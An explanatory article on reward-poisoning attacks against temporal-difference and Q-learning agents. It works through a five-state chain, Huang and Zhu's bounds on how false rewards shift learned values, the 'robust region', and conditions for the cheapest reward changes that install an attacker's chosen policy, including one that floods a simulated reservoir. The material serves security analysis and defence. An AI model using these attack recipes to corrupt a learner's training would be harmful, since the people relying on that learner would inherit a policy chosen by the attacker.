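# Attacking temporal-difference learning agents through reward manipulation: cost, effectiveness and the role of discounting

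## Temporal-difference learning and the attack on its rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Temporal-difference learning is one of the field's central families of methods. A temporal-difference learner estimates how much reward it can expect in the long run from each situation, and revises one of these estimates after every step.

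Rewards are a temporal-difference learner's only evidence about which outcomes are good. An attacker who can alter those rewards before they reach the learner can change its estimates and, with enough control, its behaviour. In this attack, called reward manipulation or reward poisoning, the attacker changes the rewards that arrive during training but not the environment itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards as one of five targets of attack, along with the environment and the learner's observations, actions and policy. An earlier survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), describes false rewards as the most direct, and perhaps the easiest, way to trick a learner into a harmful strategy.

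### States, values and a five-state chain

A state is the situation the learner is in. In each state, the learner picks an action, and the environment then moves it to a next state and gives it a reward. The learner picks actions using a policy, a rule that assigns each state either an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. Five states are arranged in a row, and the learner can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the rightmost state, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the learner moves left in the leftmost state, it hits a wall and stays where it is, but still receives −0.1. Without an attack, the best policy is to move right in every state. The attacker wants the learner to move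 left in the leftmost state and right in the others.

From the left end the goal is four moves away, with rewards of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and finally 0.9 (the 1 minus the cost of the last move). The learner does not simply add these up. It uses a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so the four rewards get weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729:

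−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.385

That is the value of the left-end state, which is the discounted sum of rewards the learner can expect from there under a given policy, in this case the best one. Discounting also keeps this sum finite when the learner never stops. A learner that pushed against the wall for ever would lose 0.1 at every step, and at γ = 0.9 its discounted sum would be −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

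Working back from the goal one state at a time gives the same values. The value of a state equals the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the next state (the Bellman equation). The state beside the goal is worth 0.9. The one before it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, the next −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.539, and the left end −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.539 = 0.385.

To choose between actions, an agent needs a value for each action in each state, called the Q-value. This is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action in that state and acting well from then on. The chain's Q-values are below, with the states numbered from the left.

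| State | Q-value of moving right | Q-value of moving left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0.3851 | 0.2466 | 0.1385 |
| 2 | 0.5390 | 0.2466 | 0.2924 |
| 3 | 0.7100 | 0.3851 | 0.3249 |
| 4 (beside the goal) | 0.9000 | 0.5390 | 0.3610 |

Moving left in state 1 pushes the learner against the wall, so it receives a reward of −0.1 and stays where it was. The Q-value of that move is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851 = 0.2466. The action gap, meaning the difference in true Q-value between the best action and the one the attacker wants, is 0.3851 − 0.2466 = 0.1385. The wasted move accounts for 0.1 of this, and the one-step delay to all later rewards accounts for the other 0.0385. Zhang and colleagues do not state the gap, but three of the four attack thresholds they report for this chain are fixed multiples of it (they found the fourth by simulation). The gap is smallest at the left end, which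 makes the learner easier to attack there.

### The two update rules

A learner that knew the environment's rules could compute that table and be done. Normally it starts with guesses and corrects them from experience. The simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), estimates the value of each state under a given policy. Whenever the learner goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes the assignment

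V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the current estimate, and α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the correction to apply. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as the discrepancy between the current estimate and an improved target, r + γ V(s′). The target is better because it includes one real reward, r, although γ V(s′) is still an estimate.

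Sutton and Barto explain the idea with a commute in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later she is stuck in a traffic jam and expects the drive to take another 25. A Monte Carlo method, which learns only from completed outcomes, would not update the original estimate until she got home, whereas a temporal-difference method starts shifting it from 30 towards 50 minutes immediately.

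TD(0) only scores a policy. Q-learning, the method under attack in most of the early work, also finds one. It keeps an entry for every pair of state and action and updates the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner mostly takes the action with the largest entry, but sometimes takes a random one to keep sampling the alternatives. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it takes a random action on one step in ten.

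Both methods have convergence guarantees. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) states that the TD(0) estimate converges to the true value function with probability 1 under appropriate conditions. It also places TD(0) and its variants at the core of deep-learning agents such as DQN, which use a neural network instead of a table. For Q-learning, the usual conditions are that the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee applies to the rewards the learner receives, even if an attacker has changed them. If the attacker falsifies the same reward in the same way every time, Q-learning still converges, but to the values defined by the falsified rewards.

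### One false reward, by hand

A TD(0) learner with α = 0.5 follows the go-right policy on the chain. It has finished learning, so its estimates for states 1 to 4 are the correct 0.385, 0.539, 0.71 and 0.9. When it moves from state 3 to state 4, the unaltered reward is −0.1, which would produce no correction, since −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.71 = 0. The attacker subtracts 0.4, so the learner receives −0.5.

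- Temporal-difference error: −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.71 = −0.4
- New estimate for state 3: 0.71 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.51

The estimate has dropped by 0.2, the step size times the perturbation (the amount the attacker added to the reward). No other entry has changed.

In the next episode the learner passes from state 2 to state 3, and this time the attacker does nothing.

- Temporal-difference error: −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.51 − 0.539 = −0.18
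- New estimate for state 2: 0.539 + 0.5 × (−0.18) = 0.449

An unmanipulated reward has now produced a wrong correction, because the target included the corrupted estimate for state 3. The effect is smaller in state 2, whose estimate drops by 0.09, which is α × γ × 0.2. It will be smaller still in state 1 when the learner next moves from state 1 to state 2. A Monte Carlo learner would have applied the full effect at the end of the first episode, to every state it had passed through before the false reward.

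The effect of a single false reward also fades. The next unaltered reward for moving from state 3 to state 4 raises the estimate for state 3 from 0.51 to 0.61, the one after that to 0.66, and later ones bring it back to 0.71. To do lasting damage, the attacker has to keep altering the reward. If he subtracts 0.4 every time the agent moves from state 3 to state 4, the estimate for state 3 settles at −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, state 2 at 0.179 and state 1 at 0.061.

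The attack has removed 84% of the left end's value, but a learner that chose its own actions would still make the same decisions. In state 3, moving right is worth 0.31 and moving left 0.061, and moving right is also worth more in the other states.

A much smaller change to the rewards can be enough to change the decision. Suppose the attacker leaves the reward for moving from state 3 to state 4 alone and adds 0.15 whenever the learner pushes against the wall. Each push then earns a reward of 0.05 instead of −0.1, and pushing forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, more than the 0.385 from heading for the goal. In state 2, moving right (0.539) is still better than going back to the wall (0.35). A Q-learner that visits every state often enough therefore learns exactly the policy the attacker wanted.

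A larger bonus would spoil this. With a bonus of 0.3, pushing against the wall forever is worth 2, and even in state 4, one step from the goal, walking back to the wall is worth more (1.19) than finishing (0.9). Altering one reward has made left the best move in every state. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* reports the same effect from earlier work, in which poisoning one state's reward changed the learned strategy in many states.

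### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) specifies an attacker by objective, available actions, and information. The rest of the literature fits that scheme well enough, but papers differ on all three, so it is easy to compare results for different attackers by mistake.

The two calculations above serve different objectives. Subtracting 0.4 near the goal distorts value estimates, which is worthwhile if someone uses the estimates themselves, for example to forecast costs. Rewarding pushes installs a target policy, the behaviour the attacker wants the learner to adopt in all states or only some. Huang and Zhu analyse value distortion for temporal-difference learning and policy installation for Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on installing policies, but mention other aims, such as steering the learner towards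 or away from certain states. In one additional experiment, against a DQN agent, their attacker tries only to make the learner perform as badly as possible.

Zhang and colleagues assume the most knowledgeable attacker. Their white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and at every step he sees the learner's whole Q-table, its state and action, the next state and the true reward. Only future random draws are hidden from him. Huang and Zhu's attacker is an insider who has seen all the states, actions and rewards so far, and may or may not know how the environment works. A black-box attacker has to infer both the environment and the algorithm from observation. White-box assumptions favor the attacker, so a proof that he must fail even under them is strong evidence of safety, while a demonstration that he succeeds is weaker evidence of danger.

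Zhang and colleagues limit each change in reward to at most Δ in either direction. An attacker may also have access only to the rewards of certain states, or be restricted to fixed attacks. A fixed attack always alters the reward for the same state and action (and next state) in the same way, as the 0.15 bonus does, whereas an adaptive attack also takes into account what the learner has learned so far. Huang and Zhu call fixed attacks "stealthy", which is slightly misleading because their definition requires only consistency, and a fixed attack can change rewards by very large amounts.

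The attacker manipulates rewards during training. Many earlier papers study attacks on a finished policy, in which the attacker might change a few pixels of a video-game frame to cause one bad action. Such an attack can do serious harm, but it leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that has learned a bad policy from false rewards keeps that policy until accurate rewards correct it.

How would anyone get at the rewards? Recommender systems take them from clicks, purchases and viewing time, all of which users control. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that pays its user a compliment and reads the sentiment of the reply as its reward, so a hostile user only has to answer angrily. In Huang and Zhu's example, a self-driving car's reward depends on its distance from the destination as measured by GPS, and an attacker who spoofs the GPS signal produces false rewards and, in time, wrong routes.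 (That attack corrupts the car's idea of where it is as well. The pure case is one where a remote supervisor sends the reward and the attacker alters it in transit.)

These scenarios are hypothetical. The closest thing to a documented case is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a real-world example, but they do not show that Tay learned from rewards, let alone by a temporal-difference rule.

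### Four ways to count the cost

"Cheap" has at least four meanings in this literature.

The largest perturbation is the most the attacker adds to or subtracts from any one reward. It is the natural measure if the victim discards implausible rewards, because one oversized value could then reveal the attack.

The size of the change to the reward table is the distance between the original table, which has an entry for each state and action, and the altered one. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Euclidean distance. Its attacker picks the reward table closest to the original that makes the target policy the best one by a chosen margin. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) allows a family of distances. Each entry counts once, however often the learner visits it. This measure can rank attacks differently from the largest perturbation.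 For example, altering ten entries by 0.1 each gives a larger Euclidean distance (0.32) than altering one entry by 0.2 (0.2), even though the largest perturbation is smaller. The measure makes little sense for adaptive attacks, which may alter the reward for the same state and action by different amounts at different times.

Total perturbation over time adds up every change the attacker makes, which is the right measure if each false click costs money. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) uses this measure and counts an environment as attackable only if the total grows more slowly than the length of training and the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

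Finally, Zhang and colleagues count all the steps on which the learner's Q-table disagrees with the target policy. This count does not include the amounts added to the rewards.

The wall example shows how much these measures can differ. A bonus of 0.15 for each push teaches the learner the target policy. So does a penalty of 1.5 each time it moves right from the left end, because that move is then worth 0.385 − 1.5 = −1.115, which is less than the −1 it gets from pushing forever without a bonus. The penalty is ten times as large as the bonus, whether measured by the largest perturbation or by the change to the reward table.

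Over time the order reverses, and the bonus costs the attacker more than the fine. A learner that has adopted the policy collects the bonus on nearly every step but incurs the fine only when it experiments. If it takes a random action one time in ten, and half of those are pushes, the bonus costs about 0.14 per step at the left end and the fine 0.075. If the learner gradually stops experimenting, the cost of the fine falls to zero, while the bonus still costs 0.15 per step. The attack in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* has the same structure as the fine, since it changes the reward only when the learner deviates from what the attacker wants. Under such an attack, a no-regret learner, one whose average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero over time, deviates less and less often.

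Comparing attacks by the number of steps they need gives yet another ranking. Zhang and colleagues ran two hand-designed attacks on the five-state chain, 1,000 times each. Under a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2, the learner was off target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. Under an adaptive attack with Δ = 1, the average was 30.4 steps, about 300 times lower, though this attack could also change any one reward by five times as much.

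## 2019 to 2020: how far false rewards move learned values

Before anyone compared attacks by speed, Huang and Zhu (2019) worked out how far a given change in the rewards can move the values a learner ends up with, in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*. In a 2020 chapter, they extended the analysis from Q-learning to temporal-difference learning under a given policy. Both works use costs, which the learner tries to minimise. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so restating the results in terms of rewards turns minimums into maximums and leaves the size of every perturbation the same.

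Their main result is that if a fixed attack changes the rewards by at most c, the learned values change by at most c / (1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9. The change reaches this limit when the learner receives the same extra reward c on every step forever, because the discounted sum then rises by c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

### Why learning still settles

A fixed attack leaves Q-learning's convergence guarantee intact, because the learner might as well be in another environment with a different reward table.

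The 2019 proof splits each update into an expected part and noise. The expected part pulls the Q-table towards the solution of the Bellman equation with the false rewards in it. The noise comes only from the randomness of the next state, and it averages out. The false reward adds no noise, because it is the same number on every visit. The proof needs the false rewards to be bounded, and it needs step sizes whose sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The learner then converges with probability 1 to the one table that satisfies

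Q̃(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q̃(s′, a′)

where r̃ is the falsified reward and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state.

Convergence helps an attacker who wants the learner to keep a particular policy. To prevent convergence instead, an attacker could alternate between two false reward tables for longer and longer periods, and the theorem would not apply.

Convergence does not require strict consistency, though. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study an attacker who replaces each reward with only a small probability ε. They prove that TD(0) still converges, to a weighted average of the correct solution (weight 1 − ε) and a solution the attacker controls (weight ε). Because the replacement rewards can be any size, the attacker can move this average to any value, however small ε is. In the five-state chain,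 subtracting 0.4 from every reward for moving from state 3 to state 4 lowered the estimate for state 3 to 0.31. An attacker who could replace only one in a thousand of those rewards would get the same result with a reward of about −400.

So a temporal-difference learner is not safe just because false rewards are rare. The limit on how far its learned values move has to come from the size of the average change in reward, which is the quantity in Huang and Zhu's upper bound.

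### TD(λ) and features

The chapter covers TD(λ), a more general method than TD(0), with an extra setting, λ, between 0 and 1, that controls how far back each correction reaches. After every step, the learner computes the usual temporal-difference error and uses it to correct its estimates for the state it has just left and the earlier states, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), which changes only the state just left, while λ = 1 gives a step-by-step version of Monte Carlo learning. Under TD(0), taking 0.4 off that same reward once lowered only the estimate for state 3. With λ = 1, it would also have immediately lowered the estimates for state 2 by 0.18 and state 1 by 0.162.

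The chapter also drops the assumption that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, which is impractical when there are millions of states. A learner with linear features describes each state by a few numbers and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, so it only has to learn the weights. However, it usually cannot represent the true values exactly, and a correction prompted by one state changes the estimates for others.

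Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that TD(λ) with linear features converges with probability 1 when the learner follows a single endless path through a finite environment and keeps revisiting its states without a fixed period. The proof still holds when Huang and Zhu replace the true rewards with falsified ones.

### Deriving the ceiling

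The derivation measures changes with a weighted norm. If d(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s in the long run, the size of a set of changes x(s) is

‖x‖ = √( Σ d(s) x(s)² )

This is a root-mean-square weighted by how often the learner visits each state, so a large error in a rarely visited state adds little.

The proof works because ‖Px‖ is never larger than ‖x‖. Here x is any set of numbers, one per state, and P replaces each number with the average of the numbers at the states the learner might go to next. The inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares and, since d is the long-run distribution, each state has the same weight before and after a move.

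Now let η(s) be the perturbation in each state and e(s) the resulting change in the learned value. TD(λ) settles where its estimates equal its own targets, or rather the closest match to those targets that the features can express. The targets mix real rewards with estimates. Writing down this condition with and without the attack, and subtracting, leaves

e = Π [ η + γλPη + (γλ)²P²η + … + (1 − λ)(γPe + λγ²P²e + λ²γ³P³e + …) ]

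Π is the projection, which finds the closest set of values the features can express. The terms in η are the false rewards, and the terms in e are the learner's corrupted estimates, which feed back through the targets.

- Projection never makes anything larger in the weighted norm, so ‖e‖ is at most the size of the bracket.
- P never makes anything larger either, so the reward terms add up to at most ‖η‖ (1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = ‖η‖ / (1 − γλ).
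- By the same reasoning the estimate terms add up to at most ‖e‖ × γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ).

Multiplying through by 1 − γλ gives

(1 − γλ) ‖e‖ ≤ ‖η‖ + γ(1 − λ) ‖e‖

Collecting ‖e‖ on the left, its coefficient is 1 − γλ − γ + γλ, which is 1 − γ. Hence

‖e‖ ≤ ‖η‖ / (1 − γ)

and λ has dropped out. A higher λ lets in more of the false rewards directly but makes the learner lean less on its corrupted estimates, and in the worst case the two effects cancel exactly.

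Huang and Zhu's published proof leaves out the projection. They cancel a matrix from both sides of an equation, which is invalid when there are fewer features than states, the usual reason for using features. The bound still holds when the projection is included, because the TD(λ) update followed by projection is a contraction in the weighted norm, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) relies on the same fact in a setting without attackers.

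An attacker can reach the upper bound by adding the same amount c to every reward. Every true value then rises by c / (1 − γ), and a learner whose features can represent a constant learns exactly that shift at any λ.

### A random walk with 20 states

Huang and Zhu illustrate the result by simulating a learner on a row of 20 states. It moves left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it stays put half the time. It receives a reward of −1 in the two end states, −2 in their neighbours and so on down to −10 in the middle two, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner has three features (a constant, the position and its square), so its value estimates always form a parabola. They run TD(0) and TD(1) on the same path of 100,000 steps, and without an attack both fit the true values fairly well.

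The attacker then changes only the reward in state 20, from −1 to −20. Both sets of estimates become badly wrong, including those for states whose rewards did not change.

Huang and Zhu plot these estimates. The equations for the same walk can also be solved exactly, which gives the long-run change in each value:

| | Separate estimate for each state | TD(0), three features | TD(1), three features |
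|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −0.02 | −8.8 | −8.3 |
| State 7 | −0.2 | +7.1 | +5.7 |
| State 15 | −6.9 | −15.3 | −15.0 |
| State 20 | −70.9 | −54.5 | −50.7 |
| Average over all states | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Size in the weighted norm | 20.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

In this walk the learner spends a twentieth of its time in each state, so the weighted size of the perturbation is 19 × √0.05, about 4.25, and the ceiling is about 42.5. The attack lowers the average reward by 19/20 = 0.95 per step, which produces the average change of 0.95 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The ceiling applies to the root-mean-square change, shown in the bottom row, which is about 20, a little under half of what the bound allows for a perturbation of that size.

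Most of the change in the estimates for distant states comes from the features. A learner with a separate estimate for each state would hardly change its estimate for state 1, which is 19 moves from the false reward. Here the estimates lie on a parabola, so fitting the drop at state 20 changes the whole curve. The estimate for state 1 falls by more than 8, while the estimate for state 7 rises. That rise could help or hinder an attacker, depending on his aim.

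The weighted norm also understates the attack's effect on its target, state 20, whose value falls by 50 to 71. If a state is visited a twentieth of the time, a ceiling of 42.5 in the norm allows its value to change by up to 42.5 / √0.05 = 190.

### Does λ affect robustness?

Because λ does not appear in the bound, Huang and Zhu conclude that the learner's choice of λ "does not affect the robustness" of the algorithm. This holds for the worst case over all attacks whenever the features can express a constant, because the uniform perturbation then reaches the bound at every λ. It can fail for a particular attack. In the random walk, the values learned by TD(0) move by 20.4 and those learned by TD(1) by 19.1, a difference of about 7%.

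The change e in the learned values obeys the same equation as the values themselves. It is what the learner would have learned in an environment whose only rewards were the attacker's perturbations, so λ affects e in the same way it affects ordinary learning. Bertsekas's *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* had already given a simple example in which the learned values depend on λ. At λ = 1 they are the best least-squares fit to the true values, and they get steadily worse as λ falls towards 0, in some cases becoming very poor. If every state has its own estimate, every λ leads to the exact values.

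λ also matters to the victim's total error, which Huang and Zhu bound by adding the damage from the attack to the error the features cause anyway. For the second part they use Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound, which at γ = 0.9 is the best error the features allow at λ = 1 and 2.3 times that error at λ = 0. TD(0) can therefore start out further from the truth, with or without an attacker.

Huang and Zhu also generated 100 random perturbations, trained a learner under each, and plotted the total error against the size of the perturbation. The results agree with the bound. All 100 runs used TD(1), so the experiment did not test whether λ matters. Random perturbations are also a weak test of a worst-case limit, because their increases and decreases partly cancel, while an attacker would choose changes that do not cancel.

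### The same ceiling for Q-learning

A Q-learner also chooses its actions, so a false reward can change which states it visits as well as its value estimates. The upper bound on how far those estimates move is still the same, and its proof is shorter. The proof uses the largest change in any entry of the Q-table, without weighting entries by how often they are visited.

Suppose two Q-tables differ by at most x in every entry. Their maximums in any state also differ by at most x. The Bellman update multiplies the next state's maximum by γ, so after one update with the same rewards the tables differ by at most γx. This is the contraction property. Now let x be the largest difference between the table learned from true rewards and the one learned from false rewards, and let Δ be the largest perturbation. Each table reproduces itself under its own update, so

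x ≤ Δ + γx, and therefore x ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

In the 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu title this theorem "No Butterfly Effect", meaning that a tiny change in the rewards cannot cause a huge change in the learned Q-values. The inequality also applies outside security. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) derives it in terms of rewards for a wider class of environments, as a first step in explaining unstable behaviour in language models, and calls it a standard result in dynamic programming. The inequality holds for all four kinds of attacker that the 2019 paper distinguishes, from an omniscient one who knows the whole environment to a blind one who sees nothing, because the Q-values depend only on the reward table the learner ends up facing.

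The five-state chain shows when a false reward changes a Q-value by more than its own size. Without an attack, pushing against the wall has a Q-value of 0.2466. If the attacker adds a small bonus for each push, every 0.01 of bonus raises that Q-value by 0.01, because the learner's best plan is still to push at most once and then head for the goal. When the bonus reaches 0.1385 (the action gap), pushing and moving right are tied at 0.3851. Above that, the best plan is to keep pushing and collect the bonus every time, so each further 0.01 adds 0.1. Doubling the bonus from 0.15 to 0.3 therefore quadrupled the value of pushing.

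Huang and Zhu show that this pattern is general. If the attacker varies only one reward, every learned Q-value is a piecewise linear function of that reward, and its slope changes where the best policy changes. While the best policy stays the same, an attacker who knows the environment can calculate the effect of a perturbation exactly. A Q-value changes by the full 1 / (1 − γ) times the change in reward only where the learner receives the altered reward at every step.

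### The robust region

The ceiling on values gives a minimum price for changing behaviour. To install a target policy, the attacker must push the learned Q-table into the set of tables in which that policy's action is strictly the best in every state. Let D be the distance from the true Q-table to the nearest point of that set, again counting the largest change in any entry. The false rewards have to move the table by at least D, and a perturbation of size Δ can move it by at most Δ / (1 − γ). So the attack must fail if

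Δ < (1 − γ) D

Huang and Zhu call the rewards that satisfy this condition the robust region: a ball around the true reward table with radius (1 − γ)D. (Since the measure is the largest perturbation, the "ball" is really a box, in which each reward may vary by the same amount.)

In the chain, the attacker wants the learned value of pushing against the wall in state 1 to exceed that of moving right, which is 0.1385 higher. The smallest change to the table that closes this gap raises the entry for pushing and lowers the entry for moving right by half the gap each, so D = 0.0693 and the radius is 0.1 × 0.0693 = 0.0069. A fixed attack that changes every reward by less than 0.0069 cannot teach the learner to push against the wall.

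The region depends on the target. If the attacker also wanted the learner to turn back in state 4, where the gap is 0.3610, the radius would be 0.018. Huang and Zhu point out that an attacker who finds he can't achieve his goal can compute the regions for other policies and pick one with a smaller radius.

They suggest that the learner can also use the region to judge its own robustness, but this is harder because the radius depends on the true Q-values, which a learner under attack does not have, and on a target policy, which it would have to guess. However, if the learner knows a limit Δ on the perturbations, it can use the ceiling to infer that the true Q-values are within Δ / (1 − γ) of its learned ones. An action whose learned Q-value exceeds all the others by more than twice that amount is therefore also the best under the true rewards.

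The robust region is a very conservative guarantee. In the chain, an attacker who can add reward only to pushes needs a bonus above 0.1385, twenty times the radius. The proof allows for false rewards that move the Q-values of the two competing actions in opposite directions by the maximum amount. That can hardly happen here, because after a single push the learner is back in the same state with the same future. Leaving the robust region is necessary for the attacker but not sufficient. Huang and Zhu also derive exact conditions under which false rewards make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen, and they test their results on a simulated water reservoir.

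The factor 1 − γ shrinks the radius as γ approaches 1, but D also changes with γ, so the formula alone does not show that agents with γ closer to 1 are easier to manipulate.

### Stable values, unstable policies

When actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change in those values is enough to change the policy. Huang and Zhu prove that the distance between the sets of Q-tables that favour any two policies is zero. If every entry in a Q-table is 1, raising the entries for one policy's actions by any amount, however small, makes the table favour that policy. Two tables made this way for different policies can therefore be almost identical and still prescribe different actions in every state.

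Huang and Zhu describe this result as counterintuitive and favourable to the attacker, but it shows only that the two sets touch, not how close a particular learner is to the border. If the true best action is unique in every state, D is greater than zero and the robust region has some width. The chain's learner has a gap of at least 0.1385 in every state, so a tiny perturbation does not change its policy.

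Xu proves that when actions have exactly tied true values, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can change which one a learner chooses. He raises the Q-value of one tied action by a small amount ε and runs the Bellman equation backwards to find rewards that produce the altered Q-values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most (1 + γ)ε. The favoured action is then the only best one, so a learner that had been choosing another must switch. Randomising between tied actions does not prevent this, because a learner that splits its choices evenly between two of them goes from choosing the favoured one 50% of the time to 100%.

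Switching the learner between exactly tied actions loses it no true reward. The switch matters only if the attacker, or someone else, cares about something the rewards leave out. More generally, the limit on how far false rewards can move values also limits how much true reward the victim can lose. A fixed attack can make a bad policy look better by at most Δ / (1 − γ) and the best policy look worse by at most the same amount, so the policy the victim learns is worse than the best one by at most 2Δ / (1 − γ) in true value.

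With the 0.15 bonus in the chain, that limit is 3. The actual loss from the left end is 1.385, the difference between heading for the goal (0.385) and pushing against the wall forever (−1 in true rewards). This is ten times the action gap because the gap counts only one wasted push, while the attacked learner repeats the mistake at every step.

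## 2019 to 2020: the cheapest reward change that installs a chosen policy

A decade before Huang and Zhu, Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes studied a similar problem with a benign motive, in a 2008 paper and in another with Yiling Chen in 2009. In this problem, called policy teaching, an interested party wants an agent to behave in a certain way but cannot give it orders, so it adds limited incentives to the agent's own rewards. The agent then works out its best policy with the incentives included. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues use the same name for attacks in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), and note that attacking a learner is mathematically equivalent to teaching one.

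An attacker can use the robust region to identify reward changes that are too small to work. The attacker also needs to know which changes do work, and which of those is the smallest.

### When a false reward table works

Huang and Zhu give an exact condition for discounted reward. Under a fixed attack, a Q-learner settles on the target policy if and only if the false rewards r̃ satisfy

r̃(s, a) + γ × the expected value of Ṽ(s′) < Ṽ(s)

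for every state s and every action a other than the target action. Ṽ is the value of following the target policy forever, counted in false rewards. So a single departure from the target policy, followed by a return to it, must always lose.

To confirm that the target policy is optimal under the false rewards, it is enough to check single departures from it. If none of them improves the return, Ṽ solves the Bellman equation for those rewards, and that equation has only one solution. In the five-state chain, this means checking four inequalities, whereas comparing the target policy with every other policy would take 15 comparisons, a number that grows exponentially with the number of states.

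Suppose the attacker adds a bonus b to every push against the wall, so that pushing forever is worth 10b − 1. The inequality for state 1 sets the minimum b, which is again the action gap of 0.1385. The inequality for state 2 sets a maximum, because walking back to the wall must be worth less than moving right. This requires −0.1 + 0.9 × (10b − 1) < 0.539, so b must be below 0.171. The bonus of 0.15 is within this narrow range, while 0.3 is far above it.

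Ṽ is a linear function of the false rewards, so all the inequalities are linear. If the attacker minimizes the Euclidean size of the change to the reward table, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly. If he minimizes the number of altered entries instead, the problem is combinatorial and usually much harder.

For the chain, the Euclidean problem can be solved by hand. The smallest change has a size of just over 0.1365, compared with 0.1385 if the attacker raises only the reward for pushing. It adds 0.1345 to that reward and subtracts about 0.01 from each reward for moving right. An attacker who instead minimises the largest change to any single reward adds just over 0.103 to the reward for pushing and subtracts the same amount from all four rewards for moving right.

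### Attackers confined to some states

An attacker may be able to alter rewards only in certain states. In those states he can always make the unwanted actions bad enough that the agent avoids them. Elsewhere he can influence the agent's choices only indirectly, by changing what the target policy earns in the states he controls and therefore how attractive it is to reach them.

An attacker passes Huang and Zhu's test if some pattern of changes in the states whose rewards he can alter favours the target action over every alternative in all the other states at once. He can then scale the pattern up until it outweighs any true rewards. The result of the test depends only on the target policy, the discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities, and he can compute it with linear or convex programming. An attacker who fails the test may still succeed, but only if the true rewards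 happen to suit him.

In the chain, an attacker confined to states 3 and 4 cannot install the target policy, however much he changes the rewards there. He cannot change the reward for pushing, so pushing forever is worth −1. Pushing beats moving right in state 1 only if −0.1 + 0.9 × V(2) is below −1, which requires V(2) to be below −1. But in state 2, going back to the wall is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1, so the learner moves right there only if V(2) is above −1. An attacker who controls state 2 can avoid this contradiction by taking a little over 1.539 off the reward for moving right there and a small amount off the reward for moving left.

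### The water reservoir

Huang and Zhu test their conditions on a simulated hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels. At each level, the learner either opens a valve to send water through a turbine or shuts it to store water. Opening the valve when the reservoir is full prevents an overflow. They invented the transition probabilities and set the discount factor to 0.8. Their costs and Q-values are below, with the signs reversed so that costs become rewards.

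| Water level | Reward for shutting | Reward for opening | Q-value of shutting | Q-value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −30 | 5 | −8.71 | 26.61 |
| Medium | −6 | 10 | 15.48 | 27.19 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 19.12 | 15.30 |

The best policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The first attacker wants the learner to shut it at the full level too, which would cause a flood. The robust region has a radius of 3.532, so he must fail if he can change rewards by at most 3.5. If he alters only the reward for shutting the valve at the full level, he has to raise it by 35.3, ten times the radius.

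A second attacker wants the valve shut at the full level and open at the other two, which floods a full reservoir and drains a low one. Huang and Zhu build this attack in two steps. They first choose rewards for the three target actions more or less arbitrarily (−3, −2 and −1 from full to low), which gives the target policy values of −15, −7.14 and −5. They then set the reward for each other action 1 below the limit in their condition: −8.40 for opening at the full level, 1.34 for shutting at medium and −0.34 for shutting at low. (The paper prints 10.86 instead of 8.40 as the first of these costs. The attack works with either number.)

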